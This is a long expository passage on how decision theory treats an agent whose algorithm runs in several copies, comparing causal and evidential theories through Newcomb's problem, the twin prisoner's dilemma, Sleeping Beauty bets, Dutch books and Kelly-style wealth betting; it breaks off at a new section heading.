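# What counts as an agent's action when the same algorithm runs in many copies

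## The problem: one decision procedure, several places where it runs

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is not certain what will follow from its choice. In its standard problems, one agent makes one choice at one place and time. In a smaller group of problems, the same decision procedure runs more than once: in a person and that person's exact duplicate, in someone who wakes several times with no memory of the earlier awakenings, in a simulation, or inside a device that predicts what the person will do. Philosophers have argued about such cases since 1969 and still disagree about what counts as the agent's action in them.

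The difficulty arises even when one program runs on just two computers, in identical rooms. Both runs receive the same input, have no contact with each other, and press either a green button or a red one. The program's owner then receives $4 if both runs press green, nothing if both press red, and $10 if they press different colours. Which button is better to press?

### Local act, output, policy

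In this report, the algorithm is the decision procedure considered apart from any machine or brain that runs it, and an instance is one run of the algorithm at one place and time. The question about the buttons then has at least three answers.

Someone might look at a single instance and ask what it should do while the other carries on as it would have anyway. What that one instance does is its local act. If the other instance presses green, then green brings in $4 and red brings in $10, so red is better. (If the other presses red, green is better, by $10 to nothing.)

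Someone else might ask what the algorithm should return on this input. If the algorithm does not randomise, every instance that processes the input returns the same output, so the instances press the same colour in both rooms and cannot win the $10. Pressing green in both rooms yields $4 and pressing red in both yields nothing, so green is better.

On the widest reading, the agent's action is its whole policy, the rule that assigns an output, or a probability for each output, to every possible input. Suppose each instance draws its own random number and presses green with probability p. The owner's expected payoff in dollars is then 4p² + 20p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of $6.25 at p = 5/8. If the program could read room numbers on the wall, a better policy would be to press green in room 1 and red in room 2, which would earn $10 for certain.

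So the advice is red, or green, or green five times in eight, and nobody has changed the payoffs along the way.

Game theorists can model this kind of situation as a game of imperfect recall, in which a player forgets something she once knew. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes among the model's uses a single agent that runs several times in one environment, where one copy does not know what another copy just knew. The example is an AI agent that developers test in simulation before they trust it with the real task, and that has to act in the real world without knowing how it acted in the simulation. In the model, decision points that the player cannot tell apart form an information set, and a strategy assigns each information set one probability distribution over actions. The two rooms make up one information set, and a strategy is what the button example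 calls a policy. Tewolde and colleagues exclude strategies that use a shared random device to correlate the player's choices at different decision points, because such a device would be a form of memory. A shared coin would be useless in the two rooms anyway, since both instances would read it the same way and press the same colour.

### Expected utility, and three ways to compute it

An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* puts it in a form close to this, where A is an act and S runs over the possible states of the world:

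EU(A) = Σ P(S if A) × U(A and S)

The encyclopedia's example shows why the words "if A" matter. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, and concludes that he should not study. He has forgotten that studying changes his chance of passing. Everyone in the debate agrees that the probabilities must depend on the act, but they disagree about what sort of dependence this should be.

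Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses ordinary conditional probability. It treats the act as a piece of news and ranks acts by how good the news would be:

EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A and S)

Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act would bring about. One of its several formulations, which Robert Stalnaker suggested in a letter of 1972, uses the probability of the conditional "if A were performed, S would obtain", written A > S:

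EU(A) = Σ P(A > S) × U(A and S)

If the act has no influence on S, the probability of that conditional is the probability of S. The two formulas differ whenever an act is evidence of something it does not cause. For example, if a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will also land heads, even though the first toss does not affect the second.

Ex ante evaluation steps back from the moment of choice altogether. It ranks policies by how they look before the problem begins, with a sum over every history h that might unfold:

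EU(π) = Σ P(h | π) × u(h)

A policy π with the highest value is ex ante optimal. In the two rooms, the ex ante optimal policy is to press green with probability 5/8.

A CDT instance that is sure the other will press green values red at $10 and green at $4. An EDT instance running a deterministic program values green at $4 and red at nothing, because it treats its own press as evidence about the other room. These values match those of the output reading, but the EDT instance is still evaluating a local act. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) gives versions of both calculations for games with imperfect recall. In the CDT version, the player changes her action only at the current decision point, while in the EDT version she changes it throughout the information set. The paper also shows that the two calculations coincide in games where no single play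 passes through the same information set twice. Within this class of games, the two theories can therefore disagree only when several instances face the same input in the same course of events.

### The twin dilemma and Newcomb's problem

In the prisoner's dilemma, two people who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or to defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the twin version, the two players reason exactly alike, and they know it. The philosopher David Lewis gave this version the following payoffs in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979). Each player may take $1,000 or leave it. If a player leaves it, the other player receives $1,000,000.

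| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate (leave the $1,000) | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Defect (take the $1,000) | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick (1969) introduced Newcomb's problem to philosophy in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor with an excellent record has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, or left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing.

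Newcomb's problem has the same payoffs as the table above, with "the million is there" and "the box is empty" as the column headings, and Lewis argued that this is no coincidence. Newcomb's problem requires only that the agent's choice have no effect on the prediction, not that the prediction come first. Nor does anyone need to make an explicit prediction, as long as the million depends on some process that could have served as one. The best such process is simulation, which means building a replica of the agent, putting it in a replica of her predicament, and seeing what it does. The most readily available replica is another person in the same predicament, such as the other prisoner, so the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side.

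One calculation covers both cases. Let q be the agent's probability that the million is coming. Under CDT nothing she does now can alter q, so leaving the thousand is worth 1,000,000q and taking it is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever q is. Under EDT with a perfect twin or a perfect predictor, leaving the thousand is worth $1,000,000 and taking it is worth $1,000. EDT can also favour cooperation when the twin is a poor replica. Let a be the agent's credence (her degree of belief) that the twin cooperates given that she does, and b her credence that the twin defects given that she does. EDT favours cooperation when 1,000,000a is greater than 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − b), or a + b is greater than 1.001. As Lewis found, the average of the two credences has to exceed only 0.5005, so the twin need be only slightly more informative than a coin toss.

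Lewis would take the thousand in either case, no matter how alike the twins were, because he thought that taking it would not affect whether he got his million. In 1981 he called the alternative "an irrational policy of managing the news".

The philosopher John Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, thought this missed something. He imagined a perfectly symmetrical, deterministic universe in which he meets his mirror-image double. When he throws a stone at a bird, the double throws one too. Leslie granted that he throws only one stone, since the second leaves the double's hand. But by throwing his own stone, he can ensure that the double throws too and that a bird dies in the other half of the universe. He called this "quasi-causing" and held that it is as good as causing for getting things done.

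Leslie challenged the argument that defecting is better whatever the other player does by replacing the replica with an actor who watches the agent and imitates her. The agent's choice now causes the actor's, yet Leslie observed that a four-cell table can still make defection look best in every column, although it would be foolish to rely on it. That is a fair point about tables, but it does less damage to Lewis's position. Lewis can agree about the actor and deny that the replica is similar, because the agent's behaviour causes the actor's but not the replica's. Leslie and Lewis disagree about whether an agent's options include what she can guarantee as well as what she can cause, which is close to a disagreement about what her action is.

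Some causal theorists evaluate acts and dispositions separately. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they can hold that a rational person should cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor makes its prediction, but that one-boxing is irrational when the time comes. Ex ante evaluation favors one-boxing under the formula given earlier, which conditions on the policy, as EDT does. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) adds a qualification. If someone judges policies in advance by their causal effects, the answer depends on how far in advance she judges them. If the predictor worked from the agent's DNA at birth, no later commitment could influence the prediction, so CDT would recommend two-boxing at any time after her birth.

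### Sleeping Beauty and self-locating belief

The twins know which of them is which, but in other cases an instance does not know which one it is. It then needs a self-locating belief, which is a credence about which instance it is, or about where and when it is. Someone who knows every fact about the world can still be unsure of this. The standard example is from Elga's *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000). Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. On heads they wake her once, on Monday. On tails they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and in between they give her a drug that erases her memory of the first awakening. She knows all this in advance. The problem is how confident she should be, when she wakes, that the coin landed heads.

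The argument for 1/2 is that Beauty learns nothing new when she wakes. She was certain beforehand that the coin was fair and that she would wake at least once, so her credence in heads should stay at 1/2.

The quick case for 1/3 is that, over many repetitions, about a third of all awakenings follow heads, so Beauty's credence in heads on any given awakening should be 1/3. A halfer can reply that heads comes up in half of the experiments, and that the question was about the coin. Elga's main argument instead considers what Beauty should believe if she learned more. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, Monday and Tuesday would feel exactly the same to her, so she should think them equally likely. Tails-Monday and tails-Tuesday therefore deserve equal credence before she learns anything. If she learned instead that it was Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2. The researchers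 could just as well wake her first and toss the coin afterwards, and the order should make no difference to what she believes, so she can treat the coin as a fair one that nobody has tossed yet. Heads-Monday and tails-Monday therefore also deserve equal credence. All three possibilities are equally likely, so each gets 1/3.

Each answer extends to a general rule. Thirding gives each possible situation a credence equal to the expected number of instances in it, divided by the expected number of instances overall. In Beauty's case, each of the three situations has an expected number of 1/2 and the total is 3/2, so each gets a credence of 1/3. Halfing keeps each world's prior probability and divides it among the instances in that world.

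| | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirding | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Halfing | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

In anthropics, the study of what observers can infer from their own existence, thirding is called the self-indication assumption (SIA), and halfing is close to the self-sampling assumption (SSA).

Both rules have odd consequences. A thirder's credence in heads drops from 1/2 to 1/3 between falling asleep and waking on Monday, although she has learned nothing that rules out any possible world and the drug has not yet affected her memory. Elga accepted this, explaining that Beauty's position in time becomes relevant to the coin only once she wakes. A halfer who is told that it is Monday and updates in the usual way moves to (1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3 for heads, which is a strange credence for a fair coin that has not yet been tossed. Double halfers reject that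 update and stay at 1/2 throughout. Which credence leads to good bets depends on the decision theory used with it.

The same reasoning applies to duplicates in space. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), Elga argued that a man who learns that someone has created a duplicate of him should be as confident that he is the duplicate as that he is the original. Cooper and colleagues note that thirders and halfers both divide their credence evenly among the instances within a world. In the two rooms, there are two instances in every possible world, so both rules give each room 1/2. The rules give different answers only when the number of instances varies between possible worlds.

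Self-locating beliefs fit naturally with the local act. An instance can work out the causal value of pressing red in each place it might be, weight each value by its credence in being there, and add them up. This is the indexical framing, in which the agent chooses as "this instance". Under the logical framing, the agent chooses the algorithm's output, and hence what every instance with that input does. Functional decision theory (FDT) is the best-known proposal that uses the logical framing.

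### Which variable the formula is about

A formal definition of "this action raises expected utility" would be useful. The obvious definition compares the action's expected utility with that of whatever the agent would otherwise have done. Writing it down requires a variable for the action.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that choosing the best action usually means maximising a function f(a), which assumes that outcomes are a function of the action. This holds for someone playing a video game, who influences the game only through the controller. An agent that is part of the world has no such controller. Because the world is larger than the agent, it may contain other copies of the agent, and then the agent's input and output channels are no longer well defined. They consider two robots that run the same source code and have had the same experiences, and say that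 whether one should act as though it controlled both depends on where one draws the boundary around "yourself".

*Reflective Oracles* (2015) has the same gap in a more formal setting. It models an environment as a program with the agent's decision-making component embedded in it. To find the causal value of an action, one simulates the environment with that component's output signal replaced by the action. This procedure is clear when there is one component, but the two-room world has two output signals, and one could replace either or both. Cooper and colleagues mention another view, which some philosophers have defended, that the agent chooses the logical fact of what her choice is, and the physical acts follow from it.

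Suppose the program in the two rooms currently presses green every time and earns $4. Even if everyone agrees on the payoffs, how the program works and that both rooms contain it, the sentence "pressing red raises expected utility" has no definite truth value until someone specifies whether "pressing red" refers to the local act, the output or the policy. Write u(x, y) for the payoff when this instance presses x and the other presses y. If the variable is the local act, the comparison is between u(red, green) and u(green, green), and red gains $6. If it is the output, the comparison is between u(red, red) and u(green, green), and red loses $4. If it is the policy, the answer depends on how likely red becomes. Lowering the probability of green from 1 to 0.9 raises the expected payoff to $5.04, while lowering it to 0 reduces the payoff to $0.

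## Choosing as one instance: bets in the Sleeping Beauty problem

An instance that does not know which instance it is chooses a local act based on its self-locating beliefs and on whether it counts the effects of other instances making the same choice. Halfers and thirders disagree about the beliefs, and CDT and EDT disagree about which effects to count, so there are four combinations. Bets in the Sleeping Beauty problem show what odds each combination would accept.

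### The price of a coupon

Each time Beauty wakes, a seller offers her one coupon at the same price. It pays £1 if the coin landed tails and nothing if it landed heads. Because the offer is always the same, she learns nothing from it about the coin or the day. Her gains and losses are added up after the experiment, and she wants the total to be as large as possible. (The answers could change if, at each awakening, she cared only about the bet she made then.) What is the most she should pay for each coupon?

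On Sunday the question is easy. Call the price x, in pounds. If her policy is to buy at every awakening, she loses x on heads and gains 2(1 − x) on tails, because on tails she buys two coupons. The expected value of the policy is

½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2

which is positive as long as x is below 2/3. The ex ante answer is therefore about 67p, even though the coin is fair.

Now suppose she has just woken and follows CDT. She holds fixed whatever she does on any other day. Buying adds 1 − x to the purse if the coin landed tails and takes x out of it if the coin landed heads. If t is her credence in tails, the expected gain is

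t(1 − x) − (1 − t)x = t − x

so she will pay up to t, which is 1/2 for a halfer and 2/3 for a thirder.

Under EDT, her choice is also news about the other day. The two tails awakenings are exactly alike, so she is sure that if she buys at one of them she buys at the other. Tails now brings in 2(1 − x), and the expected value of buying is

t × 2(1 − x) − (1 − t)x

This falls to zero at x = 2t/(1 + t), which is 2/3 for a halfer and 4/5 for a thirder.

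| | Credence in tails | Purchases counted on tails | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT halfer | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| CDT thirder | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| EDT halfer | 1/2 | 2 | 2/3 |
| EDT thirder | 2/3 | 2 | 4/5 |
| Ex ante | 1/2 | 2 | 2/3 |

Any price limit other than 2/3 can cost her money. At 60p, the CDT halfer always declines the coupon and misses an average gain of 10p per experiment. At 75p, the EDT thirder always buys it and loses an average of 12.5p per experiment.

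Tails brings two awakenings and heads only one, and the ex ante calculation includes the extra awakening once. The CDT thirder also counts it once, by giving tails a higher credence. The EDT halfer does so by treating one choice as deciding two purchases, while her credence stays at 1/2. The CDT halfer leaves the extra awakening out, and the EDT thirder counts it twice. If Beauty woke four times on tails, the right price would be 4/5, but the CDT halfer would still pay 1/2 and the EDT thirder would pay 16/17.

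### Hitchcock's Dutch book

A bookie can turn the CDT halfer's bad prices into a certain loss. *Beauty and the Bets* (Hitchcock 2004) uses a Dutch book against halfers to argue that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3. On Sunday the bookie sells her a £15 bet on tails, and each time she wakes he sells her a £10 bet on heads, all at even odds.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday | −15 | +15 |
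| Monday | +10 | −10 |
| Tuesday | no bet | −10 |
| Total | −5 | −5 |

A CDT halfer considers each bet fair when she is offered it, and she would want it if the terms were a few pence better for her. But if she accepts every bet, she loses £5 however the coin lands.

A Dutch book counts against someone's beliefs only if the bookie doesn't exploit information she lacks. Hitchcock's bookie therefore sleeps and wakes when Beauty does, with the same loss of memory, so he has to offer the same bet each time. This requirement rules out a book that Joseph Halpern proposed against thirders. In Halpern's version, Beauty first bets £15 on heads, and on Monday she accepts a second bet that loses £20 on heads and wins £10 on tails. A thirder considers the second bet fair, but the two bets together lose her £5 either way. If the bookie makes the second offer only on Monday, however, Beauty can infer that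 it is Monday. Her credence in heads then returns to 1/2, and she refuses. If he also makes the offer on Tuesday, she finishes £5 ahead on tails.

Hitchcock's own argument has a gap elsewhere. As Frank Arntzenius had pointed out in 2002, a halfer need not accept the waking bet. Conitzer (2015) sets out the reasoning in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*. If an EDT halfer accepts the bet and the coin landed tails, she accepts it on both days and loses £20. The bet is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 20 = −£5 to her, so she declines it and the Dutch book fails.

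Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, pressed this objection but constructed a new Dutch book for the same conclusion. Their bookie waits until Beauty has learned that it is Monday. She can then be at only one awakening, however the coin lands, so her choice covers a single bet under either decision theory. A LessWrong post, *simple dutch books versus sleeping beauty halfers*, gives a version with numbers. The Sunday bet loses $14 on heads and wins $16 on tails, and the Monday bet wins $11 on heads and loses $19 on tails. A halfer whose credence in heads rises to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday expects to gain $1 from each bet when it is offered, but together the bets lose her $3 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

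Double halfers, who keep their credence in heads at 1/2 after learning the day, refuse that Monday bet. The same post describes a different Dutch book against double halfers who follow CDT. At every awakening, they are offered a bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $8 on tails. When they learn that it is Monday, they are offered another that loses $11 on heads and wins $15 on tails. They accept both bets and lose $1 however the coin lands. An EDT double halfer again avoids the loss, because she expects the first bet to lose $16 on tails over the two awakenings and so values it at −$3.

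The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz denies that a sure loss shows the CDT halfer to be irrational. In *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, he compares her to two clones who each have a box. Both boxes contain $60 if a fair coin landed heads and nothing if it landed tails. If the boxes are empty, each clone pays $40 for every box that either of them opens. Opening her box improves a clone's expected payoff by $10 whatever the other does, but if both open, each expects to lose $10. Schwarz, who accepts CDT, thinks each should open her box anyway, since neither controls the other. He regards Beauty's bets on waking as the same game, played between her Monday and Tuesday selves.

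The comparison with the twin dilemma is exact for a CDT halfer, but only because her credence in heads is ½. A CDT thirder values a bet that wins $60 on heads and loses $40 on tails at ⅓ × 60 − ⅔ × 40, or about −$6.67. She declines it at every awakening, which is also the best policy ex ante, so she faces no such dilemma. Schwarz can explain how a rational halfer loses money, but his explanation is not a reason to be a halfer.

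### Briggs's pairing

In 2010 the philosopher R. A. Briggs proved a general result behind these examples: thirders who follow CDT and halfers who follow EDT are both immune to Dutch books. The two kinds of bettor accept exactly the same bets. Let P(w) be the prior probability of a world w, N(w) the number of awakenings in it, and X(w) what a single bet pays there. A CDT thirder has a credence in w proportional to P(w) × N(w) and expects her choice to bring in X(w). An EDT halfer has a credence of P(w) and expects her choice to bring in N(w) × X(w). Either way, she accepts when

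Σ P(w) × N(w) × X(w) > 0

and this is also the condition for accepting the bet at every awakening to be a good policy ex ante.

Hitchcock's Dutch book works against halfers who follow CDT, and Briggs supplied a matching one against thirders who follow EDT. On Sunday Beauty bets £15 on heads at even odds, and at each awakening she is offered a bet that loses £20 on heads and wins £5 on tails. An EDT thirder has a credence of 2/3 in tails and expects to win £10 from two bets if the coin landed tails. Her expected value for accepting is therefore ⅓ × (−20) + ⅔ × 10 = 0, so a small sweetener is enough to make her accept. She then loses about £5 whether the coin landed heads or tails.

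The proof assumes that Beauty is certain to bet the same way at awakenings she cannot tell apart, and that accepting a bet gives her no evidence about the coin. Conitzer points out that it also assumes she has the same information every time she wakes. Without this assumption, EDT bettors can fall for a Dutch book whether they are halfers or thirders. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* follows Briggs in pairing EDT with halfing, and uses a generalised form of double halfing in its EDT solution concept.

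Briggs concluded that causal theorists should be thirders and evidential theorists should be halfers. Briggs granted that it is odd for a belief about a coin to depend on a theory of choice, but replied that the usual arguments for having probabilistic beliefs at all, such as Dutch book arguments, are already partly practical. Briggs also objected to halfing, and so to some extent to EDT, because a halfer's credence can shift when she learns something irrelevant. Suppose Beauty sees red paper on one day and blue paper on the other, if she is awake, and a second fair coin decides the order. Whichever colour she sees, she can rule out one of the four combinations of the two coins, the one in which she would have slept through that colour. If she keeps the other three equally likely, as the usual rule for double halfers requires, her credence in heads falls to 1/3.

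### Additive games

Beauty's choices can be more complicated than accepting or refusing a bet. Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, identified a broad class of decisions in which thirding and CDT together always lead to the best policy. He called these decisions additive games, and they meet two conditions:

- The coin alone settles how many times Beauty wakes and what she knows at each awakening. Her earlier actions make no difference to either.
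- Changing her action at one awakening changes the total payoff by the same amount whatever she does at the others.

The coupon game is additive, because a second coupon adds 1 − x on tails whether or not she bought the first. In the game with two rooms and two buttons, the gain or loss from one instance switching to red depends on which button the other presses, so the game is not additive.

Conitzer proved that in every additive game, a thirder who follows CDT at each awakening maximises her ex ante expected payoff. The second condition makes it possible to write the total payoff as a sum with one term for each awakening, plus a constant that her actions cannot affect. Write π(v, a) for what action a contributes at awakening v, and P(v) for the prior probability of the coin result that leads to v. Consider all the awakenings that share the same information. If she takes action a at each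 of them, their contribution to her ex ante payoff is

Σ P(v) × π(v, a)

When she wakes with that information, her credence in being at v is P(v)/C, where C is the expected number of awakenings with that information. She therefore maximises

Σ (P(v)/C) × π(v, a)

which is the ex ante contribution divided by C. No action changes C, so both calculations rank the actions in the same order. In the coupon game, C is 3/2. Dividing the ex ante value 1 − 3x/2 by 3/2 gives 2/3 − x, which is exactly what the CDT thirder calculated on waking.

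A halfer divides each world's probability among its awakenings, so she gives too little weight to awakenings in worlds that have many. Conitzer shows the effect with a choice between Left and Right. At a heads awakening, Left pays 3 and Right pays nothing. At a tails awakening, Right pays 2 and Left pays nothing. A CDT halfer compares 3/2 for Left with 1 for Right and chooses Left. But always choosing Right pays 4 in total on tails, so its expected total is 2, compared with 3/2 for always choosing Left. If Left pays 5 instead of 3, always choosing Left is the better policy, with an expected total of 5/2 compared with 2. An EDT thirder still chooses Right, because she compares 5/3 for Left with ⅔ × 4 = 8/3 for Right.

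The proposition also explains why Hitchcock's method cannot work against a CDT thirder. If she knows in advance which bets she will face, and taking one affects neither her awakenings nor the other bets, the bets form an additive game. She maximises her expected payoff, and she could refuse every bet and lose nothing, so she never accepts a set of bets that is certain to lose.

None of this protects her when payoffs depend jointly on several awakenings. Korzukhin's *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) constructs a Dutch book against her in a generalised Sleeping Beauty scenario. Korzukhin argues that it supports halfing when combined with Briggs's book against EDT thirders, and counts against CDT itself when combined with Hitchcock's book. *simple dutch books versus sleeping beauty halfers* classifies the game as non-additive and points out that a CDT thirder who keeps deliberating may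 settle on refusing the bets, so her theory does not force her to lose.

### What the bets show about credences

In an additive game, a CDT halfer's expected payoff, as calculated on Sunday, can be lower than a CDT thirder's but never higher. Conitzer thinks this gives thirding some merit but does not settle what Beauty should believe. A halfer can reply that once she is awake, she should maximise expected payoff by her current beliefs, whether or not the result agrees with Sunday's calculation. Alternatively, she can adopt EDT. Profit is also an unreliable sign of true belief, since someone who wrongly thinks that red comes up two times in three at roulette may bet on red and win.

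Bradley and Leitgeb, in *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, accept that Beauty should bet as though her credence in heads were 1/3, but deny that it should be 1/3. In their view, credences are a bad guide to betting when the size or existence of a bet depends on the outcome and the bettor cannot tell. They imagine someone who receives two offers of an even-money bet on heads, one after the other. If the coin landed tails, both offers are real. If it landed heads, one is real and she hallucinates the other. She has the same experiences either way, so her credence in heads stays at 1/2, and each of the four possible offers has a probability of 1/4. With a stake of s, accepting is worth

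−s/4 − s/4 + s/4 + 0 = −s/4

She should refuse, even though she thinks heads and tails are equally likely. Bradley and Leitgeb say that replacing the hallucination with sleep, and adding amnesia, turns this example into Beauty's case.

Draper and Pust found the criticism unconvincing, and the analogy between hallucination and sleep does look weak. If the person in the example learned that the current offer was real, she could rule out one of the four possibilities, and her credence in heads would fall to (1/4) ÷ (3/4) = 1/3. Beauty knows that her offer is real, because she is awake. A halfer can answer that Beauty has nothing to rule out, since on waking she never considered it possible that she was asleep. But the original question was whether being awake is evidence about the coin, so the analogy does not help answer it.

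If Beauty will pay at most 67p, she could have a credence of 2/3 in tails and an act that covers one purchase, or a credence of 1/2 and an act that covers two. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, notes that EDT with halfing generally leads to the same decisions as CDT with thirding, so we can't infer Beauty's credence or her decision theory from her behaviour alone. He concludes that probability is the wrong tool for these problems and derives her decisions without giving her any credence about which awakening she is in.

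One way to isolate the credence is to stop adding up Beauty's payoffs across days. Conitzer imagines a Beauty who receives chocolate immediately after each choice and cares only about the very near future. What she does on the other day doesn't matter to her, so CDT and EDT agree. If the coupon paid in chocolate, she would pay up to her credence in tails. But she would no longer care about her total over the experiment, which was what made one price better than another. Conitzer doubts that such a restricted case can teach us much more than a version of the problem with no decisions in it.

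Rewarding accuracy instead of profit leads to a similar difficulty. The Brier score penalises Beauty's credence in heads, h, by the square of its distance from the truth, which is 1 if the coin landed heads and 0 if it landed tails. If we add up the penalties from every awakening, her expected total is ½(1 − h)² + ½ × 2h², which is lowest at h = 1/3. If we instead take the average penalty in each experiment, the expected value is ½(1 − h)² + ½h², which is lowest at h = 1/2. Briggs argued that causal theorists should use the total and evidential theorists the average, which again gives causal theorists 1/3 and evidential theorists 1/2.

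Other arguments don't involve rewards. In *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, Conitzer (2015) attacks the rule that produced the trouble with coloured paper, under which Beauty eliminates the worlds that her evidence excludes and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. In his example, she always wakes on both Monday and Tuesday. She sees the result of one fair coin on Monday and of another on Tuesday, but she cannot tell the coins apart. If she sees heads, it seems obvious that her credence that the two coins match should stay at 1/2. The Halfer Rule excludes only the world with two tails and gives each of the other three a credence of 1/3, so her credence in a match falls to 1/3. It would also fall to 1/3 if she saw tails, and it would return to 1/2 once someone told her the day. Thirders get 1/2 throughout, because two of the four possible awakenings with heads occur in the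 world where both coins landed heads.

This strange credence need not affect an EDT agent's bets. Suppose that whenever she sees heads, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 on a match, and she treats buying it as evidence only about other awakenings at which she sees heads. She buys two coupons in the world with two heads and one in each of the other two worlds. At a price of £x, her expected profit in pounds is ⅓ × 2(1 − x) − ⅔ × x, which is zero at x = 1/2, the correct price. A bookie could not detect the mistake from her bets, which suggests that betting arguments are a poor test of the Halfer Rule.

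Halfers can avoid the result by treating the present awakening as a random draw from the awakenings in the actual world. Beauty is then certain to see heads if both coins landed heads and has a 1/2 chance of seeing heads if only one did, so her credence that the coins match is 1/2. But in the original problem, the same method gives 2/3 for heads once Beauty knows it is Monday, so anyone who uses it is vulnerable to Draper and Pust's Dutch book.

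Thirders continue to find arguments that do not depend on money. Milano's *Bayesian Beauty* models the problem in a standard Bayesian framework and finds that thirding satisfies the usual principles of rational belief. Ackermans's *Sleeping Beauty* (2024) argues for thirding by analogy with a case in which Beauty has a lucid dream on each day. The argument needs only ordinary updating, a principle of indifference, and the principle that credences should match known chances. Together with the two-coin example, these arguments make a stronger case for 1/3 than the Dutch books do, because an EDT halfer cannot answer them by changing how she counts her purchases.

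### Betting a share of one's wealth

The bets so far have fixed stakes, and the usual measure of success is expected money. *Sleeping Kelly* (Abramowitz, 2025) rejects that measure. In the paper, Beauty bets a fraction of her wealth at even odds, once on Sunday and once at each awakening, without knowing how much she has. Let a be the fraction she bets on tails on Sunday and b the fraction at each awakening. Heads multiplies her wealth by (1 − a)(1 − b), and tails multiplies it by (1 + a)(1 + b)².

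Expected wealth is highest when she stakes everything every time (a = b = 1). This multiplies her wealth by four on average, but she finishes with either nothing or eight times what she had. If she carries her wealth from one experiment into the next, she is certain to go bankrupt eventually. Abramowitz borrows another example from Ole Peters and Murray Gell-Mann, in which a coin toss adds 50% to a player's wealth on heads and removes 40% on tails. The average gain is 5% per toss, but one heads and one tails together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so someone who keeps staking everything will almost certainly be ruined.

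He therefore has Beauty maximise the long-run growth rate of her wealth, a rule known as the Kelly criterion after John Kelly, who proposed it in 1956. Over many experiments about half the tosses land heads, so the typical growth factor per experiment is the square root of

(1 − a)(1 + a) × (1 − b)(1 + b)²

The first part is highest at a = 0 and the second at b = 1/3, so Beauty should bet nothing on Sunday and a third of her wealth on tails each time she wakes. Her wealth will then grow by about 8.9% per experiment.

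On Sunday, Beauty maximises ½ log(1 − b) + log(1 + b). On waking, a thirder who considers a single bet maximises ⅓ log(1 − b) + ⅔ log(1 + b). This is two thirds of the Sunday expression, so the same stake b is best at both times. A halfer who considers a single bet weights both logarithms by ½ and so stakes nothing.

Abramowitz then lets a bookie set the bets and has Beauty accept only those that would make her wealth grow. A thirder accepts a Sunday bet when the product of its heads and tails multipliers is above 1. She accepts a waking bet when its heads multiplier times the square of its tails multiplier is above 1. Multiplying these conditions shows that the product of her overall heads and tails multipliers is above 1, so those two multipliers cannot both be below 1 and no Dutch book is possible.

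A halfer leaves out the square, so she can be led to accept bets that together lose her money however the coin lands. Suppose the waking bet adds 50% to her wealth on heads and takes just under a third of it on tails, while the Sunday bet doubles her wealth on tails and takes just over a third of it on heads. She accepts both. If the coin lands heads, she ends up with slightly less than 3/2 × 2/3 = 1 times her original wealth. If it lands tails, she takes the waking bet twice and ends up with slightly more than 2 × (2/3)² = 8/9 of her original wealth.

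Maximising growth is the right goal for someone who repeats the experiment many times and reinvests everything, since in the long run no other fixed stake does as well. But Beauty goes through the experiment only once, and the story doesn't specify what she does with the money afterwards. Abramowitz himself observes that the coin toss from Peters and Gell-Mann would be an excellent bet for someone who played many games in parallel and added up the results. Maximising the growth rate is the same as maximising expected utility when utility is the logarithm of wealth. Abramowitz is right that money and utility are different, and the logarithm is a reasonable utility function, but other risk-averse utility functions would lead to different stakes.

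His criticism of Hitchcock is less persuasive. He objects that a rational Beauty would refuse the individual bets because an endless series of even-money bets at a fixed stake ends in ruin, but Hitchcock's Dutch book contains at most three bets. If Beauty is a halfer with £10,000 and logarithmic utility, adding 3p to the winnings of each bet is enough for her to accept them one at a time, and she then loses £4.97 whatever happens. The case against CDT halfers is much the same under either goal.

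Logarithms also explain why the Sunday and waking calculations agree. Each bet multiplies Beauty's wealth by a factor, which adds a fixed amount to its logarithm whatever she stakes on other days. The experiment is therefore an additive game in log wealth, and Conitzer's proposition applies. Abramowitz's halfer assesses each bet alone, as CDT recommends. An EDT halfer would count the tails bet twice, maximise the Sunday expression and stake a third of her wealth, as the thirder does. An EDT thirder would stake three fifths, and her wealth would grow by only about 1.2% per experiment.

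## Whose gains an instance pursues

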